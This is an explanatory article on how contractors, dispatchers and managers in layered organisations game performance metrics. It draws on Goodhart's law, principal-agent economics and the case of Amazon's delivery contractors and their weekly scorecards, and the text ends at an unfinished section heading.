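# How intermediate managers and contractors game performance metrics

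## Who measures whom in a chain of managers and contractors

A manager or contractor who stands between a company and its workers games a metric by raising a performance score without a matching improvement in the work. The company at the top of the chain, the lead firm, sets the metrics and buys or directs the work, but a site manager, dispatcher or subcontractor supervises it. This intermediary has authority over the workers, usually answers for the same numbers as they do, and often handles the records the lead firm uses to compute the score. Parcel delivery, warehousing, railway maintenance and universities all have such chains.

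### From Amazon to the driver

Amazon's home deliveries in the United States show the arrangement clearly because the chain has four layers: Amazon, a delivery contractor, the contractor's dispatcher and the driver. According to Labor Notes' *Surveillance, Stress, and No Bathrooms*, a parcel leaves an Amazon warehouse, typically passes through a sorting centre, and then goes either to the post office or, increasingly, to an Amazon delivery station, where a subcontracted driver collects it. The driver works for a delivery service partner (DSP), a company that Amazon contracts to deliver parcels and that employs or engages its own drivers. Over 275,000 drivers worked for DSPs in August 2024, according to ABC News' *US labor regulator says Amazon is a joint employer*.

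Amazon sets the metrics, and no other party in the chain scores it. It can also monitor and control much of the work. In the Shift Project's *Amazon Drives Low Wages*, a Harvard study, 60% of the Amazon drivers and warehouse workers reported that technology monitored their speed and performance. In a letter to the federal labour board, published by the Office of Senator Murphy, senators relay drivers' accounts of Amazon dictating their routes and setting the number of packages for the day. Formal authority over the drivers, however, belongs to the contractors, which Amazon describes as independent businesses that hire and manage their own employees.

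According to Route Consultant's *How Are Amazon DSPs Paid?*, Amazon periodically rates each contractor on a scorecard of several metrics and pays those in the top tiers a few cents more per package. The contractor's owner can see Amazon's figures for individual drivers. Drivr's *Our Features* describes software that lets contractors forward a personal scorecard to every driver and check who has opened it. The owner decides whom to hire and discipline and how much of the scorecard to share with drivers, but cannot change the metrics.

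The dispatcher works for the contractor and directs the day's deliveries. Amazon rates the contractor, so the dispatcher's standing presumably depends on the contractor's score. Dispatchers know things that no scanner records, such as which van has a sticking door, and they can send help to a late driver or ask a driver to try an address again. One contractor that Automotive Fleet profiled starts the day with a 15-minute virtual meeting, where drivers hear how the team did against its goals the day before.

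A driver in the same profile had 20 minutes to scan and load more than 300 packages, and loading time counts in Amazon's driver scorecard. Drivers see their own route, the warnings in the cab and whatever scores the contractor forwards. They control their pace, their care on the road and how hard they try at each door. They also have some control over what stays on the record. Top Priority Logistics, a delivery contractor, instructs its drivers to appeal unfair camera alerts, such as a distraction alert that went off while the driver adjusted the air conditioning, to get them removed from the scorecard. The company explains in its guide that alerts affect its own insurance renewal, can block a bonus and can slow the growth in its number of routes.

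### Principals, agents and proxies

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Suppose two parents want their son to learn the piano and ask his older sister to make sure he practises. The parents are the principal and the boy is the agent. The sister is an intermediary, meaning she is an agent to her parents and a principal to her brother.

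The parents work in the evenings and cannot hear the playing, so they rely on the minutes that the sister records in a practice diary. Those minutes are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the principal wants. The proxy is reasonable at first because children who practise longer tend to play better. Then the parents promise both children pocket money for every week with 150 minutes in the diary. The boy starts to spend half an hour a day on a tune he already knows, and the minutes become a poorer guide to his playing than they were before the promise. This weakening of the link between a proxy and the goal once somebody uses the proxy as a target is called a Goodhart effect. It results here from gaming, which means improving a score without a matching improvement in the goal it stands for. The boy games the diary by repeating the familiar tune, and his sister does so by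 writing down 30 minutes when he has practised for 15.

Charles Goodhart, the British economist after whom the effect is named, was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply that had moved closely with national income. By 1975 these relationships had in many cases broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. In "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies this paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalled the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation.

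The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, was about the spread of audit in British universities. Keith Hoskin had published a very similar sentence the year before. Strathern's wording covers any measure, whereas Goodhart had spoken of a statistical relationship under official control. The popular version also leaves out Goodhart's observation, in his encyclopedia entry, that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they notice that the people under them are manipulating the outcome.

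El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, increasing M beyond some point no longer improves G. In the strong form, it makes G worse, which can happen when very large discrepancies are common enough. Their basic model treats ξ as error rather than cheating, but an intermediary with access to the records can add to ξ on purpose.

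### Four responses to the same target

Top Priority Logistics also scores its drivers on their delivery completion rate, which is parcels delivered divided by parcels taken from the station. The minimum is 99.2%, and the company advises drivers to aim for 99.4% as a buffer against a bad day. If a driver at a hypothetical contractor with the same minimum left with 300 parcels and brought four back, the driver's rate would be 98.7%.

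The contractor can pass the pressure down. It might order drivers to return no more than two parcels a day, post a ranking every morning and give fewer shifts to whoever is at the bottom. Such pressure transfer turns the intermediary's own target into demands on the people below, and those demands can be stricter than the target. Top Priority's buffer is a mild case. On a load of 300 parcels, a floor of 99.2% allows two returns, and a floor of 99.4% allows one. Pressure transfer is not always gaming. If drivers knock twice and more parcels arrive, the completion rate rises because the lead firm is getting the deliveries it wanted. But drivers may also skip breaks or drive faster, which the completion rate does not capture.

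The contractor can also alter the record. A dispatcher marks the four parcels as delivered and sends them out again the next day. If the station's controls are loose, the contractor could instead leave the parcels for the four awkward addresses off the van in the morning, so the score rises from 296 out of 300 to 296 out of 296, or 100%. The four customers still don't have their parcels.

An owner who wants to shield the driver accepts the 98.7%, gives up the bonus and does not mention the number at the morning meeting. This is called buffering, where the intermediary absorbs pressure so that less of it reaches the workers. Contractors have some reason to do it, because turnover and crashes cost them money, but they may have little freedom to do so. Futurism's *Driven Nuts*, which draws on drivers' accounts, claims that Amazon often overrules contractors who put safety and retention first,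 or ends up dropping them.

The remaining option is to improve the work, starting with finding out why the parcels came back. Top Priority lists "Customer Unavailable" as the first cause of returns. A contractor could collect gate codes, message customers before arrival, and give a difficult apartment block to a driver who knows the building. More parcels would then arrive, which would raise the score. This probably takes longer than the alternatives, and the bonus is due every week.

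A lead firm that looks only at the completion rate usually cannot tell why it changed. A rise from 98.7% to 99.5% could equally come from drivers working to exhaustion, false scans or better gate codes. One act can also fit more than one category. A supervisor who enters a false scan to save a driver from dismissal is both shielding a worker and altering the record.

### How this differs from a worker who games alone

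A driver who cheats can distort only her own figures, and she risks her job if caught. An intermediary often controls the measurement itself, including who enters the data, which cases count and which errors are appealed. This control varies a lot. Amazon's contractors, who work under cameras and scanners that send data to Amazon, have less room to manipulate the figures than a site manager who keeps the injury log. Even so, one decision by a dispatcher can affect the figures of every van on the roster.

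The reward and risk of gaming a metric also fall on different people, whereas a worker who games alone generally takes both. Amazon pays the per-package bonus to the contractor, whose owner decides whether to share it. If the score depended on speed, the driver bears the injury or the crash. The driver's name is also likely to be on any false scans that raised the score.

Motives for gaming can also differ. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), an article from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, distinguishes gaming by academics from gaming by their managers. Academics manage their publication portfolios and bargain over promotion criteria, sometimes defensively, to survive in a demanding system. Managers may be trying to improve their institution's results relative to competitors. This distinction is less clear lower down a delivery chain, where a dispatcher on an hourly wage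 may be as defensive as a lecturer.

### Chains inside one firm and chains across firms

Unlike a dean and a lecturer, who work for the same university, an Amazon executive and a delivery driver work for different companies, at least on paper. This affects both what those at the top can find out and what they must answer for.

Inside one firm, senior management can open any file, question any worker and replace the manager in between. When the work is contracted out, its right to inspect depends on the contract, and the contractor keeps its own payroll, disciplinary notes and phone calls with drivers. Amazon is unusual because its devices send it data on individual drivers directly. But data can arrive without the context needed to interpret it. One driver told Futurism that the seatbelt sensors had failed across his contractor's vans, that the contractor reported the fault to Amazon, and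 that he lost his job anyway after seven recorded violations. If his account is right, the contractor knew the readings were false and could not get them corrected. Workers may know the least. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a paper on food delivery, describes platforms that hold vast data on couriers' behaviour but give the couriers only minimal instructions.

Legal liability for workers depends on who employs them. The drivers wear Amazon's logo, but their annual tax forms name the contractor as the employer, as FreightWaves' *Teamsters fighting deal between Amazon and NLRB on joint employer status* points out. Amazon would share an employer's duties under US labour law if it counted as a joint employer, which Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Is the Boss of Subcontractors, NLRB Prosecutors Say* (2024) describes as a company with enough control over workers' conditions to be legally responsible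 for them.

The main test of that question so far is the case of Battle Tested Strategies, a contractor in Palmdale, California. In April 2023 Amazon gave the company notice that its contract would end, and six days later the owners recognised the Teamsters as their drivers' union. FreightWaves' *Amazon loses court fight over NLRB process involving DSPs* reports the National Labor Relations Board's account, in which Amazon increased vehicle inspections that spring and grounded vans, delaying the drivers' start times. A lead firm that can inspect and ground a contractor's vans can change the conditions under which the contractor earns its score. Amazon says it ended the contract over unpaid insurance and repeated safety violations, including faulty brakes.

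The board's prosecutors concluded in August 2024 that Amazon was a joint employer, but they did not get a ruling, and the legal question remains undecided. In May 2026 an administrative law judge approved a settlement that lets an estimated 84 drivers and dispatchers claim two weeks' pay and expressly disclaims joint-employer status, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it's a joint employer*. Amazon responded that none of the union's claims "were found to be true". The Teamsters (2026) answered that the settlement did not address the merits and announced an appeal. Noah (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *How Jeff Bezos's Surrender to Trump Freed Him to Dodge Labor Laws*, that the board no longer disputes Amazon's position.

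This rule conflicts with the lead firm's need for information. Supervising a contractor's workers more closely gives the lead firm a better chance of catching gaming, but also makes it look more like their employer. A firm supervising its own workers doesn't face this trade-off because it is already their employer.

The boundary between firm and contractor also changes who can lose their job over a bad score. A poor manager inside a firm can lose their job while the workers keep theirs. The Teamsters (2026) say most delivery contractors have Amazon as their only customer, so the end of a contract closes the whole company. The union counts 35 such closures in New York State since 2018, with more than 3,500 jobs lost.

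A bill before the New York City Council in August 2026, which the Teamsters (2026) support, would require Amazon and other delivery companies to hire their drivers directly. In the city, the chain of managers and contractors would then sit inside one company instead of spanning several. A salaried supervisor would replace the contractor as the person responsible for the completion rate. The supervisor would have much the same reasons to game it, but Amazon could no longer treat the supervisor's conduct as another company's responsibility.

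## Why a manager in the middle may gain by gaming

A salaried supervisor who replaced a delivery contractor would still know more about the drivers' day than the company does. In "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986), the economist Jean Tirole showed how a supervisor can profit from such knowledge by passing on only part of it. Earlier economists had assumed that supervisors report honestly, according to Mookherjee's survey *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009). Tirole dropped that assumption in a model with three tiers: a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor whose only job is to tell the principal what conditions the agent faced.

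### A side deal between supervisor and worker

In the model Mookherjee describes, the agent brings in revenue of θ + a, where θ is how favourable conditions are and a is the agent's effort. The agent knows whether conditions are good or bad before deciding how hard to work. The principal sees only the total, so low effort in good conditions can look the same as high effort in bad ones.

Suppose a route earns a delivery company $140 on a good day and $100 on a bad day before the driver makes any effort, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Effort adds *a* dollars of revenue and costs the driver *a*²/200 dollars in fatigue, so an effort of $100 costs her $50, an effort of $60 costs $18 and an effort of $20 costs $2. On bad days the company asks for $60 of effort, which brings revenue to $160, and pays her $18, just enough to cover her fatigue. But on a good day she could bring in the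 same $160 with only $20 of effort, claim that conditions were bad and come out $16 ahead. If the company wants her full $100 of effort on good days, it has to pay her $66, which is $50 for the fatigue and $16 to match what she could gain by pretending. Economists call the $16 an incentive rent. Asking for more effort on bad days would raise this rent, which is why the company asks for only $60.

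The company now hires a supervisor, who finds proof of the conditions on half of all days. When he proves that a day was good, the company can demand full effort for $50 and save the $16. Tirole assumes that the supervisor can conceal proof but cannot forge it. For example, he can delete a dated photograph of an empty road, but he can't take one on a day when the road is jammed. The company can't detect the concealment because it can't tell the days when he hid proof from the many days when he found none.

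The driver loses $16 if the photograph reaches the company, so she would pay up to $16 to make it disappear. A supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing. This is collusion, an agreement between two layers to mislead a third. In a depot, the payment might well be a favour rather than cash. Neither of them wants to hide proof of a bad day, because that proof helps the driver, and to that extent the supervisor acts as her advocate. Tirole also assumes that the two can hold each other to the bargain although the principal never sees it. The usual justification, which Mookherjee calls "handwaving", is that people who work together for a long time can make self-enforcing agreements.

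To make honesty worthwhile, the company has to pay the supervisor at least $16 each time he proves that a day was good. He finds such proof on a quarter of all days, so the rewards average $4 a day. If he doesn't mind an uneven income, the company can cut his salary by $4 a day and lose nothing overall. A supervisor who dislikes risk will want extra pay to accept the uneven income. If he already earns the minimum wage, the company can't cut his salary, and the $16 reward uses up the whole $16 saving.

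The company can also reduce the amount at stake in collusion. If it asks for $50 of effort on bad days instead of $60, the rent falls from $16 to $12, and so does the most the driver would pay for silence. But the company gives up $10 of revenue on each of those days to save $5.50 in pay. In Tirole's general result, too, the principal pays the supervisor more, gives the worker weaker incentives, or does some of both.

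Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor, so there is no evidence to hide.

Many real intermediaries can forge evidence as well as conceal it, as when a dispatcher marks an undelivered parcel as delivered. Tirole's remedy could backfire when the intermediary has this power. If the company paid $16 for every proof of a good day, a supervisor who could forge proof would have a reason to do so at the driver's expense.

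### When gaming pays, and for whom

Tirole's supervisor gives up a reward when he lies. Most intermediaries risk a penalty instead, and for them the simplest condition is that gaming pays when

gain > probability of detection × penalty.

A hypothetical contractor has 30 drivers who each deliver 200 parcels a day, six days a week. A scorecard bonus of five cents a parcel is worth $1,800 a week. False scans would secure the bonus, but the lead firm catches them in one week out of ten and imposes a $10,000 penalty. The expected penalty is therefore $1,000 a week, and the contractor gains an average of $800 a week by cheating. If the chance of detection were above 18%, cheating would lose money. The gain is only what gaming adds, so a contractor who could earn half the bonus honestly would gain only $900 from cheating, which is less than the expected penalty.

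This condition assumes that the same party gets the gain and bears the penalty, so it has to be applied separately to the contractor and the driver. Suppose the contractor wins the bonus in a different way, by telling drivers to skip the morning brake check and record it as done. More parcels go out on time, and the contractor earns a bonus of $60 per driver per week. Suppose also that the skipped checks add a 0.2% weekly chance of a crash, which would cost the driver $20,000 in injury and lost pay and the contractor $5,000 in repairs and insurance. There is also a 2% weekly chance that somebody finds a driver's false entry and she loses her job, which would cost her $1,500 and cost the contractor $500 to replace her.

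| Expected result per driver per week | Contractor | Driver | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard bonus | +$60 | $0 | +$60 |
| Crashes | −$10 | −$40 | −$50 |
| Dismissal for the false entry | −$10 | −$30 | −$40 |
| Net | +$40 | −$70 | −$30 |

A self-employed driver who collected the bonus and bore every cost would do the brake check, because skipping it would lose them $30 a week. The contractor gains $40 a week for each driver who skips the check, or $1,200 across the 30 drivers. Whether an intermediary gains by gaming therefore depends only on its own share of the gain and of the expected penalty.

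The figures also show a limit to Tirole's account. The driver would want at least $70 a week to agree willingly, but the contractor can offer only $40, so no side deal could satisfy them both. The practice survives because the contractor controls the shifts. If refusing would cost the driver one shift a week worth $150, she is better off losing the $70. This is pressure transfer, which, unlike collusion, doesn't have to make the worker better off.

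Contractors who game the metrics risk losing their contracts. If the business is worth $500,000 to its owner, the expected loss exceeds the $1,200 weekly gain once skipping the checks raises the weekly chance that the lead firm ends the contract by more than 0.24 percentage points. But a lead firm may also drop contractors whose scores stay low. An owner near the bottom of the ranking also stands to keep the company in business by gaming, so a harsher threat may encourage gaming as much as deter it.

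### Effort moves to what the lead firm measures

An intermediary can also raise a score while doing the job worse, without falsifying anything. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills tested. Some teachers cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to the state tests to improve her own rating. In factories, paying workers per piece can also raise output while quality falls or workers neglect the machines.

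In the central model, a worker divides her effort between a task that the principal can measure and one that he cannot. How tired she gets depends only on her total effort. If the measured task carries any bonus, she puts all her effort into it, because an hour on the other task is just as tiring and earns no bonus. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide their time as instructed, since otherwise a fixed wage would produce nothing.

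Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder who hurries may skimp on courtesy and attention to detail, which a homeowner would struggle to write into a contract. Clauses on timely completion are common in commercial construction because the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality.

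When the two tasks compete less completely for the worker's effort, a small bonus can be worthwhile. If the principal can measure the first task without error, the best rate of bonus for it is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour of fast delivery is worth $20 to the lead firm but displaces half an hour of careful driving, which is worth $30 an hour. The best bonus for fast delivery is then $20 − $15, or $5 an hour. A lead firm that overlooked the displacement would pay four times as much and get less careful driving than it wanted.

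An intermediary also has to divide its time between tasks. A dispatcher who can spend an hour either collecting gate codes or contesting errors on the scorecard will tend to choose whichever raises the score faster. If a manager answers for both speed and safety and only speed is easy to measure, then under the theory it is better to split the job, with one person handling the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another handling the rest for a steadier wage.

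Contractors usually face stronger incentives than employees, and Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to who owns the assets. An employee with a large output bonus has little reason to look after the firm's equipment. A contractor who owns the equipment has good reason to look after it, and without a large output bonus might even be too careful with it. Their evidence includes fast-food chains, where franchisees at the time paid royalties of no more than 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay. This evidence concerns which contracts firms choose and doesn't measure gaming. The theory fits a delivery contractor with a single customer less well. It faces a contractor's incentives, but much of what it has built may be worth little once that customer leaves, so ownership probably restrains its conduct less than it would for a firm with many customers.

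### Choosing which target the worker will miss

Intermediaries often pass down two targets that a worker cannot both meet. Imagine a driver with 180 stops and ten hours. A stop takes three minutes, or three and a half if she follows the full safety procedure of setting the handbrake, turning off the engine and wearing her seatbelt. Following it at every stop would take ten and a half hours. She can leave nine stops undelivered, or she can skip the procedure at 60 stops and finish on time.

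The lead firm scores the contractor on both completion and safety. Suppose each undelivered stop, which always appears in the record, costs the contractor $10, and each recorded safety violation costs $25. The van's sensors catch only one in fifty skipped procedures, so 60 of them produce on average 1.2 recorded violations and cost $30, whereas nine missed stops cost $90. The contractor therefore prefers the driver to skip procedures rather than miss stops. It can encourage this without ordering it, by praising full completion every morning, giving the best routes to drivers who achieve it and leaving safety to the handbook. If the sensors do catch her, the record shows that she broke a written rule.

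Here the contractor has gamed the safety score, which makes the driving look far safer than it is. If the lead firm installed better sensors and caught half of the skipped procedures, skipping them would cost the contractor $750 a day, and the contractor would leave the nine stops undelivered instead. The driver would still miss a target, because she could meet both only with a lighter route or a longer day.

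### When an intermediary costs the principal nothing

Lead firms use intermediaries even though intermediaries have many ways to profit at their expense. Economists have tried to establish when delegation leaves the principal, here the lead firm, worse off, and they start from the revelation principle. Suppose everyone can communicate without cost, the principal can commit to a complete contract, and the people below do not collude. The principal could then ask each of them for their private information, make every decision centrally, and do at least as well as with any manager in the middle.

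Using a contractor may be less profitable for a lead firm than dealing directly with a subcontractor, because each layer keeps something for itself. Suppose a route is worth $100 to the lead firm, and a subcontractor can run it for either $40 or $60, with equal odds. Only the subcontractor knows which. If the lead firm deals directly with the subcontractor, it does best by offering $60, which the subcontractor always accepts, and it makes $40. Now suppose the lead firm instead pays a contractor a fixed price for each completed route, and the contractor hires the subcontractor. At any price below $80, the contractor earns more by offering the subcontractor $40 and accepting that half of the routes won't run. The lead firm then does best by paying the contractor about $40, and its average profit falls to $30. Economists call this double marginalisation, because two successive buyers each buy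 less to keep the price down.

An advance payment would solve the problem in this example. If the contractor paid the lead firm $40 up front and received the full $100 for a completed route, it would offer the subcontractor $60 and earn back the $40.

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995) proved a more general result for a contractor that does part of the work itself, has costs that the lead firm cannot see, and subcontracts the rest. As Mookherjee explains in his survey, delegation costs the principal nothing if three conditions hold in addition to those of the revelation principle:

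- The contractor commits to its contract with the principal before it communicates with the subcontractor. Otherwise it already knows the subcontractor's costs and can charge for that knowledge.
- The principal can monitor the total revenue and also either the contractor's own contribution or what it pays the subcontractor. The principal can then correct the contractor's tendency to subcontract too little.
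- The contractor is indifferent to risk and able to bear a loss when costs turn out high. If it is risk-averse, the principal has to pay it a premium, and if it has no reserves, the principal cannot recover the extra profit that the contractor makes in good times.

Mookherjee thinks the result applies, if at all, to supply chains such as defence procurement, where the contractors are large corporations with ample capital. Small delivery companies and salaried site managers rarely meet the third condition.

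The second condition is also easy to undermine. Suppose the principal pays a contractor 60% of the profit after subcontracting costs. If the contractor lets a subcontractor add $100 to a bill, the contractor loses $60 of its pay. But the subcontractor can secretly hand back $80 and keep $20. The contractor and subcontractor are then each $20 better off, and the principal has lost $40.

Laffont and Martimort (1998) allowed for collusion and reached a more favourable conclusion about delegation. In their model, two agents supply parts that are useless without each other, and each agent's cost takes one of two values. The principal earns the same profit by delegating to one agent as by dealing with both directly, whether or not the agents collude. If the principal must treat the two alike, or can only keep track of their combined costs, delegation still achieves this profit but dealing with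 both directly does not, because the principal can control collusion only by treating the agents differently. Delegation does this by giving one of them an advantage over the other.

Mookherjee objects that Laffont and Martimort assume that the agents' bargaining power depends on the organisation's structure. Two workers in the same union might bargain as equals under delegation or direct control. Most later papers hold bargaining power constant, and in those papers, when the agents collude, delegation cannot do better than direct control and may do worse, depending on the details. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2004) suggest that a well-informed intermediary can help the principal when it coordinates workers whose tasks complement each other, but hurts the principal when the workers are close substitutes, because it suppresses competition between them. In 2009, Mookherjee still considered the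 debate unsettled.

The more practical case for intermediaries assumes that communication is limited. A dispatcher cannot pass on all her local knowledge, and the lead firm could not process it in time for the morning's routes. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein found in 1992 that when such limits apply to everyone's reports, delegation beats central control, provided the three conditions above still hold. If the principal cannot monitor what passes between the contractor and the people below, the loss of control may outweigh the gain in flexibility. A lead firm might therefore knowingly accept some gaming in order to make use of local knowledge.

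### Motives outside the models

In all these models people know their options and calculate correctly. This makes some predictions that workplaces may not bear out.

A model of incentives can include the threat of dismissal as a penalty, but it accounts poorly for fear. A frightened driver may obey a demand that nobody would have enforced, because she cannot safely find out whether the threat is real. A dispatcher afraid of his own boss may demand false scans in a week when they are worth nothing to the contractor. Changing the true size of the penalty will have little effect on either of them.

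A supervisor who is loyal to the driver may delete the photograph of the empty road without being paid to. In Tirole's model, a $16 reward is always enough to make the supervisor report the truth, because the driver can never offer a larger bribe. But a supervisor who wants the driver to keep her job, or who would be ashamed to inform on her, may refuse a much larger reward. Loyalty to the firm has the opposite effect and can keep a supervisor honest without any reward.

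Habit matters most after a target disappears, because false entries may continue even though the gaming condition implies that they stop once the gain falls to zero. A site manager who learned from a predecessor to fill in a form a certain way may not regard it as gaming, and would have no reason to stop when the bonus ends.

Intermediaries may also misunderstand the incentives. The gain and the chance of detection in the gaming condition are the ones the intermediary believes it faces. A contractor may think that one bad week ends the contract when the lead firm looks at a longer average, or a dispatcher may enforce a rule that is no longer on the scorecard. An outsider who knew only the real terms would predict no gaming in either case.

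Mookherjee himself described most of the models as rudimentary, with one owner, one manager and one or two workers, and called for closer ties to empirical research. He listed the interaction between formal and informal control as an open question. No one had yet formalised the simple errors that arise as information passes through a hierarchy.

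## How Amazon's delivery contractors pass scorecard pressure to drivers

Amazon's delivery contractors work under most of the conditions in which these models predict gaming. A typical contractor has one customer and little capital, and part of its income depends on a weekly score. Before Amazon began fitting cameras in the vans in 2021, an app measured how safely drivers drove, and contractors could also influence what it recorded because drivers could switch it off.

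Amazon began its delivery service partner programme in 2018 and says more than 4,400 owners have built companies under it. They lease Amazon-branded vehicles, as the Shift Project notes, and Amazon sets their prices and delivery standards. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) describes a 2023 contract that binds the contractor to any programme policies Amazon adopts later. Amazon can therefore tighten its standards during a contract.

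### What Amazon scores each week

Every week Amazon rates each driver and combines the results into a scorecard for the contractor. According to an internal document cited in VICE's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), safety and compliance made up 40% of the contractor's score at the time. That part combined a driving score from a smartphone app called Mentor with the rates of unfastened seatbelts, speeding, sign and signal violations, distraction, and tailgating.

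Amazon has revised the scorecard several times since then. Johnathon Ervin owned Battle Tested Strategies, the Palmdale contractor in the joint-employer case. He testified about a tier above "fantastic" called "fantastic-plus", which must have existed by June 2023, when his contract ended. Delivery Hub, a consultancy that sells training and analysis to contractors, describes two later revisions.

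| Date | Known features of the scorecard |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Safety and compliance count for 40%, and a "fantastic" rating earns the bonus |
| By June 2023 | "Fantastic-plus" pays more per package than "fantastic" |
| Until 21 May 2025 | "Fantastic" starts at 61 points out of 100 and "Fantastic Plus" at 76 |
| From 21 May 2025 | "Fantastic" starts at 70 and "Fantastic Plus" at 85 |
| From 8 October 2025 | Safety rises from 42.4% to 44.8% of the score, and delivery quality falls from 42.4% to 40.1% |

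Delivery Hub does not give the year of the October revision, but the dates it lists fit the 2025 calendar. This appears to be the latest version with public weights. The 2026 scorecard may well differ, since Amazon changed the scorecard at least twice in 2025. An undated guide by the vendor LMDmax, online in May 2026, advises contractors who want Fantastic Plus to track the same five kinds of violation as in 2021, so that part probably has not changed.

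Amazon raised its scorecard thresholds in May 2025, which left contractors less room for error. Several measures, including seatbelts, sign and signal violations and the delivery completion rate, each count for about 10 points. Under the old threshold, a contractor with perfect results elsewhere could score zero on two of these measures and still reach Fantastic Plus with 80 points, but now it can score zero on only one. In October Amazon also began counting parcels that a driver neither delivers nor returns as defects, which makes it harder to keep a failed delivery out of the figures by leaving the parcel in the van.

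The owner of one delivery contractor told VICE in 2021 that Amazon paid an extra 15 cents per package if the fleet was rated "fantastic", which would come to $3,000 in a week with 20,000 packages. Another owner, in Washington State, said that contractors go out of business without the bonus. Amazon can also cut pay for smaller failures. In February 2023 it emailed Ervin that it would lower his rate per package because fewer than 95% of his staff had followed the uniform rules for several weeks.

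Contractors can lose work as well as bonuses. A part-time driver who supports the Teamsters' campaign writes in Truthout's *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* that contractors with bad figures risk losing their territory and eventually their contracts.

### From the fleet's score to the driver's shift

Amazon's limits apply to a contractor's whole fleet, and owners tend to give each driver a stricter one. According to the 2021 document, contractors in the top tier typically had no more than five following-distance events per 100 trips. The camera recorded an event when a driver was 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front, which is about 26 feet at 30 miles an hour. A contractor with 30 drivers who each make six trips a week would have an allowance of nine events for those 180 trips. If every driver had one event, the contractor would have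 30, more than three times its allowance.

An owner therefore has good reason to demand no events at all. Top Priority Logistics' guide for drivers, *Delivery Associate Metrics*, sets a target of zero camera alerts alongside the 99.4% completion goal. In messages that a driver posted on Reddit, another owner said he had just watched about 12 videos of somebody on the team without a seatbelt. He told his drivers that this would cost the company several thousand dollars, and that anyone with a single event would lose their incentive pay. Prompt Parcel, apparently also an Amazon contractor, takes drivers off their next scheduled shift after a red-light violation or several other safety infractions in a day. It also gives a raffle ticket to drivers who score "Fantastic" on everything for a week.

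Much of the pressure passed to drivers probably serves the goal behind the metric, since a seatbelt protects a driver even if she wears it only to keep a shift. But the same drivers also have to keep pace. The Truthout article reproduces a Reddit exchange in which a manager told a driver that he was 16 stops behind. The driver answered that he had recently come off a break and that his brakes seemed to be malfunctioning. The manager replied that the driver was now 17 stops behind and would get no help.

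Rankings add to the pressure. In the Shift Project's survey, 60% of the Amazon drivers reported a leaderboard at work. Company records that Eidelson obtained show that Amazon itself ranked each contractor's drivers for the owner, and marked in yellow, orange or red the places where it thought a driver had spent too long.

Contractors also tell drivers what to enter in the record. Top Priority explains that Amazon allows the whole company only two failed return pickups a week, whether it runs 100 routes or 500. It tells drivers never to mark an item in a way that would count as a fail, and to call the office before marking anything if they are in doubt. Calling first may simply prevent mistakes with a confusing menu, but it also gives the dispatcher a say in what Amazon learns. For deliveries, by contrast, the company has a reason to want accurate records. It warns drivers against false scans,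 such as recording that a household member took a parcel when the driver left it behind a bin, because customers complain and the complaints count against the score.

Speeding to finish a route early could also lead Amazon to give the driver longer routes later. Delivery Hub, a consultancy, says that drivers who finish early have to help slower colleagues, and that the routing algorithm then gives them larger routes. It says many drivers lose their enthusiasm in the third or fourth month, and some regularly cut corners from the fifth to the seventh. Delivery Hub sells a remedy for this, so there is reason for some caution about its account.

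### Orders from the delivery station

Owners do not always decide how much pressure to pass on. During a winter storm in early 2023, Ervin says, the manager of Amazon's Palmdale warehouse ordered him to send out his drivers even though the authorities had closed roads. Ervin sent videos of snow and traffic cones, but by his account the manager kept repeating that the drivers had to attempt delivery because "Central Ops" required it. Ervin says he feared for his contract and his team tried to comply.

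Ervin describes a similar dispute on a 107°F day in 2022. An Amazon representative complained that his drivers were behind, and when Ervin said that some parcels would have to wait, the representative threatened him with breach of contract. He testified that Amazon's "coaches" regularly set business targets for him over his objections. Amazon also questioned him during shifts about late drivers, he said, and sometimes bypassed him to send other drivers to help them.

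Ervin is suing Amazon, which denies every allegation in the suit. The company told Eidelson that owners have full control over their operations, that it monitors severe weather around the clock, and that Ervin is an outlier. Ervin's testimony at the labour board was subject to cross-examination, and the records of rankings and marked delays support his claim that Amazon followed individual drivers closely, but they don't establish what the manager said about the storm. Several other owners told Eidelson in April 2026 that they considered themselves partners and that Amazon had responded to their suggestions. Station managers may also differ a good deal.

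### Signing out of Mentor

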